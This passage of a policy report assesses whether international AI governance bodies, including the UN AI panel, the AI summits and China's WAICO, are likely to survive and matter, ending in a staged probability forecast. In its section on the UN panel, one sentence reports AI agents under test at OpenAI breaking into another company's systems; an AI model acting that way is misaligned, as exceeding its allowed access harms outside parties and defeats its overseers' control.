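| Ended without a replacement | 19 | 13% |

They compare the 13% with the 34% of treaty-based organisations that had died in an older count, and call informal bodies "remarkably durable". The comparison overstates their advantage because the 34% includes organisations replaced by successors and the 13% does not. Only 20% to 26% of treaty-based organisations have ended without a formal successor, so the real gap is much smaller.

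The dataset also misses some endings because it lists only the later body when one informal body replaces another. The G22, a group of finance officials, met in 1998 and was replaced by the G33 a year later, so it does not appear as a body that ended. Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge that they may have missed some short-lived bodies, which leave few records.

Informal bodies are also younger. The 94 that were still informal had existed for 19 years on average, or about 1,790 years in total. If the other 55 had each spent 20 years as informal bodies, the whole group would have existed informally for about 2,890 years. Nineteen endings in that time imply that about 0.7% of informal bodies end each year, or a 12% chance of ending within twenty years. Assuming 10 or 30 years instead only changes that chance to 15% or 10%. The twenty-year figure for treaty-based bodies is about 10%, so informal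 ones do not look more durable.

#### Inactivity

Vabulas and Snidal normally count a body as dead after ten years of inactivity. Using five years instead raises the share counted as dead from 13% to 18%, so about eight bodies had been inactive for five to ten years. Counting them as dead would raise the twenty-year estimate from 12% to 17%.

Eight of the 130 surviving bodies (6%) are inactive, a far lower share than the 42% of Gray's economic organisations that are dormant. But the two figures measure different things, because many of Gray's dormant organisations still held meetings while achieving little, and an informal body like that would count as active here.

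Vabulas and Snidal argue that informal bodies should be less likely to survive without achieving much, because they have no staff with jobs to defend and dissatisfied governments can stop coming. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. One of their own examples, the Weimar Triangle, is hard to classify. France, Germany and Poland set it up in 1991 to help with reconciliation, and ten years later used it to support Poland's entry to the European Union. Relations cooled after Poland's 2015 election, and Germany tried to revive the group in 2018. It never closed, and it is unclear in which of those years it did anything useful.

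#### Subject, size and influence

About 32% of informal bodies deal with security, compared with 4% of treaty-based ones. Treaty-based security bodies have been among the most likely to end without a successor, so it is mildly surprising that informal bodies do as well as they do. One reason may be that loose arrangements suit governments that want to keep information secret and stay flexible.

Informal bodies are usually small. Vabulas and Snidal found that they averaged 24 members, against 37 for treaty-based organisations, and that only 4% had more than 100. Under Roger and Rowan's broader definition, the two types are closer in size, with medians of 14 and 16 members in 2000. A forum open to every UN member would be unusual by either definition.

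Some informal bodies clearly change what governments do. The Missile Technology Control Regime imposes no legal obligations, but its 35 members are expected to follow a common policy on exports of missile technology. The Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to stop shipments related to weapons of mass destruction, has organized significant seizures. These are well-known successes, though, and no one has counted how many of the 149 had any comparable effect.

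A body founded without a treaty can become a treaty-based organisation, but the change is slow. The eleven bodies that gained both a treaty and a secretariat took more than 20 years on average. One of them, the forerunner of the Organization of American States, took 122 years. Without it, the average would probably be between 10 and 15 years, which is still long for anyone hoping that an AI summit will grow into an agency.

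### Emanations

The death rates for treaty-based organisations exclude emanations. The best evidence on emanations is still the study by Shanks and colleagues, which found that a third of the organisations that existed in 1981 were defunct by 1992. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni notes that emanations did worse than organisations founded directly by states, so their death rate must have been above one third.

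A loss of one third in eleven years is an annual hazard rate of 3.6%, compared with roughly 1% for treaty-based bodies over their first twenty years. Most of that difference probably comes from the Soviet collapse and the inclusion of inactive bodies. The study is good evidence that emanations are less durable, but it doesn't reliably measure the size of the gap.

There are two reasons to expect the difference to last. The parent organisation can usually close an emanation by a vote, without any parliament's approval. States also tend to become members automatically by belonging to the parent, and a government that never chose to join has less reason to object when the body disappears. Because membership is automatic, an emanation's long list of members is also very weak evidence of support.

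Emanations also make up a large share of new bodies. Shanks and her colleagues found that existing organisations, not governments, created most of the new bodies of the 1980s. Johnson, in *The Making of Global Governance*, found that officials from existing organisations had helped to design 65% of a random sample of 180. That category is wider than emanations and includes, for example, the International Energy Agency, whose design OECD staff negotiated with governments at the governments' invitation.

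Without a better figure, a forecaster could guess that emanations have twice the hazard rate of treaty-based bodies. An emanation's chance of ending within twenty years would then be about 36% instead of 20%. Its ending may matter less than it sounds, since the parent can hand the work to another unit.

### The climate and biodiversity panels

Two scientific panels are the usual precedents for the UN's panel on AI, and neither can order governments to do anything. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Governments founded its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, in 2012 without a treaty.

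Each body has a secretariat of well under 50 people and a budget of about $10 million a year, and relies on hundreds of unpaid scientists to write its reports. Staff numbers are a poor measure of a body whose main work is done by volunteers. A forecaster who used them alone would have put the IPCC in the riskier group, yet it has lasted for 38 years.

#### Resisting a powerful member

The IPCC also shows that a body can stay independent of the state that did most to create it. UNEP officials proposed a climate body in 1985, but the United States, the Soviet Union and many other governments opposed it. By 1987 the Reagan administration had changed its mind and drafted its own plan, which other governments quickly accepted.

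American governments later found the panel hard to steer. In 2002 the Bush administration declined to nominate the panel's American chair for a second term, after fossil-fuel lobbyists and others complained that he had not toned down its reports. It sent State Department officials abroad to campaign for an Indian economist, who won and promptly criticised American environmental policy. The panel's scientists had earlier resisted pressure in the other direction, when the Clinton administration tried to get them to report only the upper half of the predicted range of warming.

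Johnson attributes some of this independence to the IPCC's funding. Part of it comes from the panel's two parent organisations, so the United States could not control the panel just by withholding its own contribution. This explanation is convincing for the IPCC, but Johnson chose that case because its independence was puzzling, so other panels may well be easier to control.

The protection faces a harder test now. Both panels are among the 66 bodies that the United States is leaving.

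#### Evidence of effect

The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments signed the UN's climate convention two years later. In 2015, governments asked the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. IPBES published a global assessment in 2019, and governments agreed a new set of biodiversity targets in 2022.

Both panels count as consequential in the sense used here, because governments commission their work and base negotiations on it. This doesn't show that the agreements would have been weaker without them, and global emissions kept rising for decades after the first report.

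In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of developing countries, argues that such panels can prompt collective action if they balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. He writes that panels that lose this balance lose authority and wither. That is a reasonable reading of the two precedents, but both succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often other panels fail.

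The IPCC's members are governments, which approve the summary of each report line by line. This is slow and gives them a chance to weaken the wording, but it makes the findings hard to disown afterwards. The AI panel's members are individual experts who serve in a personal capacity, so the panel can publish faster, but governments can more easily ignore its findings.

### Where the AI bodies stand

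The AI bodies below have no founding treaty of their own. The World AI Cooperation Organization and the Council of Europe's convention on AI are based on treaties, so they need a different comparison.

| Body | Began | Nearest class | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI | 2020 | Informal body | Absorbed |
| AI summits | 2023 | Informal body | Active |
| Network of AI safety institutes | 2024 | Neither class fits well | Too early to say |
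| UN scientific panel on AI | 2025 | Emanation | Active |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 2025 | Emanation | Too early to say |

#### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI, which began in June 2020 with 15 members, including the European Union. It was meant to connect research on AI with government policy. The OECD hosted its small secretariat, and expert centres in Montreal and Paris supported its working groups. By the end of 2023 it had 29 members.

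In July 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's own AI programme, which involved many of the same governments. The combined body kept the partnership's name. Membership rose from 29 to 44 because the merger added the OECD countries that had not already belonged, so the increase does not show that the idea had become more popular.

The partnership therefore lasted four years as a separate body. Whether that counts as an ending depends on the dataset. Debre and Dijkstra would classify it as integrated, not dead. Vabulas and Snidal treat absorption into a formal organisation as a way for an informal body to become more formal, as when the League of Nations absorbed the Conference of Ambassadors. A forecaster who predicted in 2020 that the partnership would be "still working in 2026" would have needed to specify whether work within another organisation counted.

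#### The network of AI safety institutes

Several governments have set up public institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union said they intended to link these institutes. The network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November, with nine countries and the European Union as members.

The network's main output has been joint testing, in which institutes from different countries run the same tests on the same model and compare results. This is useful because small differences in method can change a score. The network has no founding treaty or large staff of its own, and the national institutes hold the money and expertise.

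In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its British and American members had already dropped "safety" from their own names that year. The new name could mean that the members have given up on part of the original purpose, or it could be a concession to keep the United States involved, with the testing much as before. The network's choice of tests would help show which is true, particularly whether it still tests for the most dangerous abilities.

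No published survival rate fits this network of technical officials. Vabulas and Snidal exclude such networks and count only bodies whose representatives can make political commitments for their governments. The network may be fairly safe from diplomatic quarrels because few politicians pay attention to it, but it depends on each government continuing to fund its own institute. It is barely two years old and has already changed its stated purpose, so it is too early to classify it.

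#### The AI summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there on the risks of advanced AI. South Korea held the next summit in May 2024, followed by France in February 2025 and India in February 2026.

The AI summit series has no secretariat or common budget, so each host pays for its own summit and decides whom to invite. Membership is therefore hard to track, and signatures are only a rough substitute. About 60 countries and organisations signed the Paris statement, roughly twice as many as at Bletchley, but the United States and Britain refused. The loss of the United States matters more than the thirty or so added signatories because it has most of the leading AI companies.

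The summits have produced more than declarations. Bletchley led to the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. The Seoul summit also led to the network of safety institutes.

The series is active, with four summits in 27 months and this output. Comparison with other informal bodies is also encouraging, since the G7 began as a single summit too. On the rates above, the series has about a 12% to 17% chance of ending within twenty years without a replacement. That estimate is probably too low, because the dataset is likely to be missing series that faded after a few meetings.

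The series has also moved away from its original focus on safety. The British hosts called theirs a safety summit, the French an action summit and the Indians an impact summit, and the agenda widened to include investment, jobs and access to AI in poorer countries. The series would count as a success by attendance but could be called half dormant when measured against the Bletchley declaration.

#### The UN scientific panel

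UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The General Assembly adopted the terms for both in an August 2025 resolution, which the UN presented as a way to promote sustainable development and bridge digital divides.

The panel's 40 experts were selected from more than 2,600 candidates. According to the UN, the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. The result shows that the panel can exist over American objections, but it is weaker evidence of how many governments will use the panel's work.

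The panel has moved quickly since then:

- It first met on 3 March 2026.
- It released a preliminary report on 1 July. The UN (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.
- It published its first thematic brief on 21 September, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief dealt with an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

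These dates compare well with the precedents:

| Panel | Founded | First report | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate (IPCC) | 1988 | 1990 | About 2 years |
| Biodiversity (IPBES) | April 2012 | February 2016 | Nearly 4 years |
| AI | August 2025 | July 2026 (preliminary) | 10 months |

A preliminary report takes less work than a full assessment, so the fairer comparison will be with the 2027 report. If it appears on time, the panel will have taken about as long as the IPCC. Speed also matters more for AI than for climate, because an AI assessment that took four years would describe systems no longer in use.

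The panel has already published a report and a brief, so it is active, but it is too early to call it consequential. It would be a good sign if governments cited its findings in their own laws or asked it for a particular report, as they asked the IPCC for one in 2015. Press coverage of its warnings is much weaker evidence.

Its experts' terms end on 11 February 2029, so the Assembly will have to appoint members again. That vote will be a useful measure of support, particularly if fewer than 117 states vote in favour or the United States persuades others to vote with it.

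#### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Dialogue, the panel's political counterpart, is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and other groups discuss AI policy. The President of the General Assembly launched it on 25 September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

Interest in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance was high. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, according to the UN (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the Dialogue as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members. All 193 can take part,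 but CADE's figures imply that 30 sent no delegation.

It is hard to tell from this whether the Dialogue will last. New forums usually attract ministers the first time, so attendance at the third or fourth session would be more informative. The main product of the first session was a summary by its two co-chairs, published in September. Governments did not have to agree to it, and the co-chairs noted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

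The second session of the Dialogue is due to take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The co-chairs also have to hold talks for governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, ahead of a review of the Global Digital Compact that September. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) says this makes the second session's task harder than the first's, and that both the panel and the Dialogue are "firmly in place".

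The resources of bodies without a founding treaty are less secure than their legal basis and calendars. Existing UN offices, including the Secretary-General's own, jointly serve as the Dialogue's secretariat. This let it start without waiting to recruit staff, but the UN's budget cuts could affect those offices, and their staff have other work.

The Dialogue has met only once, so it is too early to call it active. An agreed text with specific priorities from the 2027 session would be an advance on the first session, which produced a co-chairs' summary. Another such summary, with fewer ministers present, would be an early sign of dormancy.

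## Where do the treaty-based AI bodies stand?

Neither of the two main AI treaties is in force. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025, has 38 signatories and needs three ratifications, but by early December 2026 only China was known to have ratified. The Council of Europe's convention on AI has 21 signatories, including the United States, and needs five ratifications. In late October it had one, from the European Union. WAICO will probably take effect first. The convention contains firmer legal duties, but it will not create an organisation with its own staff.

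### From proposal to first ratification

The Chinese government proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Premier Li Qiang made the proposal at Shanghai's annual AI conference. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, traces the idea to AI governance principles that China published in 2023 in its paper *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. SESEC interprets WAICO as the product of years of Chinese effort to build an alternative to existing rules.

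The signing came just under a year after the proposal. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports that 29 states, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The ministry's spokesman said the total had reached 38 by 9 November, according to Yicai's Chinese news report *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

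Chinese officials call all 38 signatories "founding members", but a signatory owes no dues and cannot vote until it has ratified the agreement and the agreement is in force.

Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify the WAICO agreement on 6 November, which was 113 days after the signing. The decision, printed in full in Beijing Daily (*全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026), is one sentence long and attaches no conditions. WAICO therefore has a commitment from the state it most needs, which the International Trade Organization never got from the United States.

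WAICO is not yet operating. Three days after the vote, the foreign ministry said it was still being prepared and promised to get it running. SESEC reported after the July signings that WAICO's leadership had not been settled. Since then, there appears to have been no public announcement of a second ratification, a head, a staff or a budget.

### What the WAICO agreement provides

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, describes the agreement article by article. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, the minimum needed to create an intergovernmental organisation under the usual definition. Any state may apply to join, and members must give at least a year's notice before leaving.

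The agreement creates a Council and a Secretariat. The Council includes all the members, meets in full every year and makes the decisions, which the Secretariat carries out. The Council also elects its own chairperson and can set up subsidiary bodies.

#### Voting

The Council must first seek consensus. If every effort fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide, so China would have no formal veto. Two thirds of all members must attend. If all 38 signatories joined, that would be 26 members, and 18 votes could then carry a decision.

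Magliveras worries about what happens if only three states ratify. Two members would be enough for a meeting, and he writes that one vote could then carry a decision, though only if the other member abstained, because one vote out of two falls short of the required two thirds. He is right that an organisation this small would be little more than a bilateral arrangement.

The majority rule may also matter less in practice than on paper, as at the Food and Agriculture Organization, where votes are rare.

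#### Money

WAICO's members will owe annual contributions, on a scale that follows the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes and may also take account of members' wealth. WAICO can accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. It can also earn revenue from joint projects.

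Under a class system, each member pays a set number of equal units. If China paid 50 units and the other 37 signatories paid one each, China would provide 57% of the dues (50 of 87 units). These numbers are hypothetical because the Council has not yet set the scale, but WAICO could depend on one member for most of its dues even if every member paid in full.

The right to accept company money is unusual and worth watching because companies that sell AI systems could help fund a body that coordinates AI rules. The Council's approval would be the main safeguard.

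#### Powers

The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. Its functions include these:

- matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it
- helping countries to build their own AI skills
- coordinating national strategies, rules and technical standards
- encouraging open-source development
- supporting the UN's work on AI governance

None of these functions involves inspecting or punishing members. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could still adopt binding principles without a further treaty, which would make it more significant than the UN's AI forums. In July, however, a Chinese state television report carried in Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) called WAICO a platform for exchange and cooperation that would not put unnecessary constraints on members' AI development. If China keeps to that description, WAICO will have little formal authority, even if its voting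 rules allow more.

The planned work has also shifted. In 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. In the state television report, the first priority was instead training and other help for developing countries, followed by matching supply with demand and supporting the UN.

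This makes dormancy harder to define in advance. If WAICO ran popular training courses every year, it would be active by its current priorities. But the agreement also promises collective action on AI risks, which training courses alone would not deliver.

### Two earlier China-led bodies

The nearest precedents are the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a development bank in Beijing, and the International Organization for Mediation (IOMed), a Hong Kong-based body that helps settle international disputes. China proposed and hosts both. The table counts days from each body's signing ceremony and shows WAICO's position as of 5 December 2026.

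| Body | Signed | States that signed that day | Ratifications needed | In force | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIIB | 29 June 2015 | 50 | 10, with half of the capital | After 179 days | After 201 days |
| IOMed | 30 May 2025 | 33 | 3 | After 91 days | After 143 days |
| WAICO | 16 July 2026 | 29 | 3 | Not known to be in force after 142 days | Not known to be open after 142 days |

WAICO is well behind IOMed, the mediation body. China ratified the WAICO agreement on day 113, whereas IOMed's convention had been in force for three weeks by its own day 113. WAICO could still keep pace with the bank if its agreement takes effect by 11 January 2027.

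Both earlier bodies had people working on them before governments signed their treaties. The bank's interim secretariat dates from late 2014, and its head, Jin Liqun, became the bank's first president. IOMed's preparatory office opened in Hong Kong in February 2023, more than two years before governments signed the convention. The early start probably helped both bodies open within two months of their treaties taking effect. Chinese officials have presumably been preparing for WAICO too, but no comparable office or head is publicly known.

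The AIIB differs from WAICO mainly in offering members a stake in a bank with $100 billion in capital and the prospect of loans or construction contracts. Britain, Germany and France joined despite American objections. The capital requirement also prevented the bank from opening until governments with a large financial stake had ratified. WAICO can open with China and two small states, so its entry into force will be much weaker evidence of support.

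IOMed is closer to WAICO in its low threshold and mostly developing-country membership, but its task is narrower. A mediation body needs a list of mediators, rules and an office before it can take a case, and states use it only when they choose to. WAICO has to decide which of its many functions to pursue, then find the money and experts for them.

The AIIB and IOMed are good evidence that China can get a new organisation open quickly, but they can't provide a success rate because both opened. They are uneven evidence of what happens next, because the AIIB approved its first loans within six months of opening and now has more than 100 members, while IOMed opened only in October 2025.

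### What supporters and critics expect of WAICO

At the conference that followed the signing, President Xi Jinping called WAICO "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said it could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative and said that every nation needed a seat at the table.

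Praise at a launch is weak evidence, since guests have little reason to voice doubts. Caixin Global reports that Tokayev offered to host a regional office for Central Asia. That offer is stronger evidence because an office would cost Kazakhstan money, and ratifying and paying dues would be stronger still.

Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. China has promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. It also plans AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

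China could provide all of this without WAICO. The courses would count as WAICO's output if it runs them and helps to choose who attends. If Chinese ministries run them and WAICO contributes only its name, its Secretariat could have very little to do.

Magliveras thinks WAICO's future will be in doubt unless its membership grows well beyond the minimum. He expects many Western states to stay out, partly because the European Union and others already have their own AI rules. But he also sees a need for global regulation that the UN has failed to meet, which gives a body like WAICO an opening.

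SESEC has doubts about control because most signatories have limited AI capabilities and might adopt Chinese standards by default instead of writing common ones. It leaves the question open. It also cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 signatories cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, though these are weak indicators of how much AI expertise the signatories could bring.

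The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. If developing countries adopted Chinese standards because WAICO offered training and cheap technology, supporters would call that wider access and critics would call it dependence on China, but either way the organisation would be consequential in the sense used here.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its convention on AI opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists ten signatories on that day and eleven since, most recently Albania in June 2026. The signatories include Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay, which are not members of the Council of Europe.

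Ratification has been slower. Eunews reported that Marija Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General of the Council of Europe, hoped ratifications would quickly follow the first signatures. The first came 20 months after those signatures, when the European Union ratified on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to the Wikipedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Fifteen member states have signed and could provide the remaining ratifications.

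The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. It had only one ratification in late October, so it can't enter into force before February 2027. That would be about two and a half years after it opened for signature, which is within the normal range for treaties and not a sign of failure.

#### What the convention requires

The Council of Europe's AI treaty (2024) requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must provide for transparency, oversight and accountability. These duties apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them.

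Each government can either apply the convention's principles to other companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. The European Union declared that it will apply the principles through its existing AI Act, so ratification may change little there.

The convention also leaves out much of what worries people about advanced AI. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It generally exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. A company's work on an unreleased model would therefore usually fall outside the convention.

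Supporters value the convention as a way to spread common principles beyond Europe. Eunews reported that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen welcomed the signing with the words "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global". That overstates the link, because the convention does not require other countries to copy the act's detailed rules.

Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law who helped draft the treaty, told Reuters in September 2024 that the negotiators had watered the text down into broad principles. She criticised the national security exemption and the lighter treatment of private companies, and doubted that anyone could enforce such vague duties. The European Union's declaration partly supports her view, since a party with suitable laws can comply without changing them, though parties with weaker laws would have more to do.

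#### A conference without its own staff

The convention sets up a Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the governments that have ratified it. Parties must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it can't fine a government or overrule its courts.

The Council of Europe's existing secretariat will support the conference, and parties that are not Council members will contribute to its costs. Researchers would therefore probably not count the conference as an intergovernmental organisation, so the death rates of such organisations are a poor guide to whether it will last.

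The convention is more likely to become irrelevant than to end. It could remain legally in force for decades even if parties submitted empty reports and the conference rarely met. The quality of the parties' reports will therefore be a better sign of its relevance than its survival.

### How the two compare

| Indicator | WAICO | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 38 | 21, including the European Union |
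| Ratifications | 1 of 3 needed (China) | 1 of 5 needed (European Union) |
| Staff | None announced | Existing Council of Europe secretariat |
| Money | Dues, outside contributions and project revenue; no budget announced | Council of Europe funds, plus contributions from outside parties |
| Leading AI states | China has ratified; the United States has not signed | The United States has signed but not ratified; China has not signed |
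| Output | None yet | No reports or recommendations yet |
| Powers | Coordination of rules and standards; no listed power to inspect or punish | Binding duties and required reports; no penalties |

Counting signatories overstates WAICO's support relative to the convention's. The European Union counts as one signatory of the convention but represents 27 countries, so 47 countries in all back it, at least on matters where the Union can act for its members.

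WAICO's resources are less secure than the convention's, because WAICO has to build a secretariat and persuade members to fund it, while the convention can rely on an organisation that has operated since 1949. But WAICO's dependence on China may help it in its first few years, since China has publicly staked its reputation on the new body and is unlikely to let it close for lack of money.

Neither treaty has both of the leading AI powers. The United States signed the convention under President Biden. The Trump administration has since opposed the UN's scientific panel on AI, so American ratification looks unlikely for now. The convention could take effect without the United States, but it would then not bind the country with most of the leading AI companies. WAICO would also lack the United States, even if every current signatory ratified.

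Governments can sign both treaties, as Georgia has, and Chinese state television said that joining WAICO would not affect a country's cooperation with others. But Georgia is the only country known to have signed both, which suggests that most governments have so far stayed with one group or the other.

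## How can the evidence be combined into a forecast?

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has about a 13% chance of being in force, active and consequential at the end of 2031. It has about a 91% chance of existing then and a 53% chance of being active. These figures come from multiplying four estimates. The last one, the chance that an active body is also consequential, is mostly judgement, and it affects the result more than the other three combined.

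### Four stages

| Stage | Estimate | Range | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force and staffed by the end of 2031 | 95% | 90–99% | Judged, starting from a borrowed rate |
| Still exists, if it opened | 96% | 92–98% | Measured, then adjusted for age and subject |
| Active, if it still exists | 58% | 45–70% | Borrowed from economic bodies |
| Consequential, if active | 25% | 10–40% | Judged |

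Each percentage applies only to bodies that passed the previous stage, so a forecaster can multiply them: 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.58 × 0.25 = 0.13.

#### In force and staffed

The closest comparisons are the two earlier China-led bodies, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the International Organization for Mediation. Both opened, but two cases are too few to justify a forecast of 100%.

When a class has very few cases, forecasters usually add imaginary cases that behave like a larger class. If *k* of *n* real cases succeeded, and the forecaster gives the larger class's success rate *p* the weight of *m* cases, the estimate is (*k* + *mp*) / (*n* + *m*). Between 10% and 25% of signed founding agreements probably never produce a body, so the success rate *p* is about 82.5%. With two real cases, both successful, and a weight of ten cases, the estimate is (2 + 8.25) / 12, or 85%. Weights of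 four and twenty cases would give 88% and 84%, so the choice of *m* matters little here.

That 85% does not reflect events since the signing. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026. *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian state news site Vesti, reports that Russia accepted the agreement by a government decree published on 18 November. Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification. Under the decree, Russia's foreign ministry must notify the Chinese government, and Russia's consent presumably counts from that notification. WAICO would then need consent from only one of its 36 other signatories.

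To include this news, the forecaster first converts the 85% chance to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. This gives about 5.7 to 1. The forecaster then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common such news is among agreements that go on to produce a body than among those that don't. If the ratio for progress like WAICO's is 3.5, the odds become about 20 to 1, or 95%. The 3.5 is a judgement. A ratio of 2 would give 92%, and a ratio of 6 would give 97%.

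#### Still in existence

Technical bodies have about a 5% chance of ending in any way within ten years, economic bodies 8% and security bodies 10%. WAICO's agreement covers both technical standards and economic matching, and excludes military AI. Weighting the technical rate at 45%, the economic rate at 45% and the security rate at 10% gives WAICO about a 7% chance of ending within ten years.

WAICO will be at most five years old at the end of 2031. At a steady yearly rate, a 7% risk over ten years is about 3.6% over five, or a 96% chance of survival. Using only one of the three subject classes would put the five-year risk between 2.5% and 5%, so the choice of subject makes little difference over such a short period.

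WAICO could stop meeting in 2029 and still count as alive in 2031 under the ten-year rule on disuse. The next stage covers that possibility.

#### Active

In Gray's study of economic organisations, 52 of the 90 surviving ones (58%) were active. Nobody has a comparable figure for bodies that run training courses or write standards.

The new AI bodies offer a second reference class. Two that still exist, the AI summits and the UN's scientific panel, have clearly been active, and it is too early to classify two others. Adding ten imaginary cases with a 58% success rate to those two successes gives 65%. If a forecaster gave this class a quarter of the weight and economic bodies the rest, the average would be 60%. The difference is too small to justify moving away from 58%.

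China's support could raise the figure, because China can afford to keep WAICO active. But the 5,000 training places are China's own pledge, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), so the training programme WAICO is known for could succeed even if WAICO itself were dormant.

#### Consequential

About 12% of the organisations in the International Authority Database's sample, which includes dormant bodies such as the Arab Maghreb Union, had substantial formal authority. If no dormant body has that much authority, and 58% of the sample is active, then about 21% of active bodies do (12 / 58).

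That is too high for WAICO's formal authority in 2031, because most of those organisations were decades old and WAICO's agreement lists no power to inspect or punish members. If WAICO is active then, its chance of having substantial formal authority is perhaps 5%. But a body can also be consequential through money, technology or standards that governments rely on, and these can work much faster than legal powers.

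The answer also depends on what WAICO becomes. The figures below are judgements about two possible versions of it:

| | Platform for training and matching | Standard-setter |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 70% | 30% |
| Active, if it still exists | 60% | 50% |
| Consequential, if active | 20% | 40% |
| Active and consequential | 12% | 20% |

The first version has more weight because it is closer to the priorities that Chinese state television listed in July. In November a foreign ministry spokesman said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and skills for Global South countries, Yicai reported. A standard-setter would have more trouble getting governments to agree but would have more effect if it succeeded.

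The weighted average of the bottom row is 14.4%. Dividing it by the average chance of being active, 57%, gives the 25% used in the fourth stage. Averaging complete versions is better than averaging each stage separately, because the version that is less likely to be active is also the one that would matter more if it were active.

### The result and what it depends on

The same four estimates give a chance for every outcome at the end of 2031:

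| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Not in force, or never staffed | 5% |
| Opened, then ended | 4% |
| Exists but dormant | 38% |
| Active but not consequential | 40% |
| Active and consequential | 13% |

Dormancy is therefore a much more likely kind of failure for WAICO than death.

The chance that WAICO is consequential would be 4% if all four estimates were at the bottom of their ranges and 27% if all were at the top. Errors in the same direction at every stage are unlikely unless they share a cause. If the errors are independent, a more reasonable range is 5% to 22%.

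Changing one input at a time shows which ones deserve more research:

| Change | Chance of being active and consequential |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Chance of opening is 85%, not 95% | 12% |
| Five-year risk of ending is 12%, not 4% | 12% |
| 45% of surviving bodies are active | 10% |
| 70% of surviving bodies are active | 16% |
| 10% of active bodies are consequential | 5% |
| 40% of active bodies are consequential | 21% |

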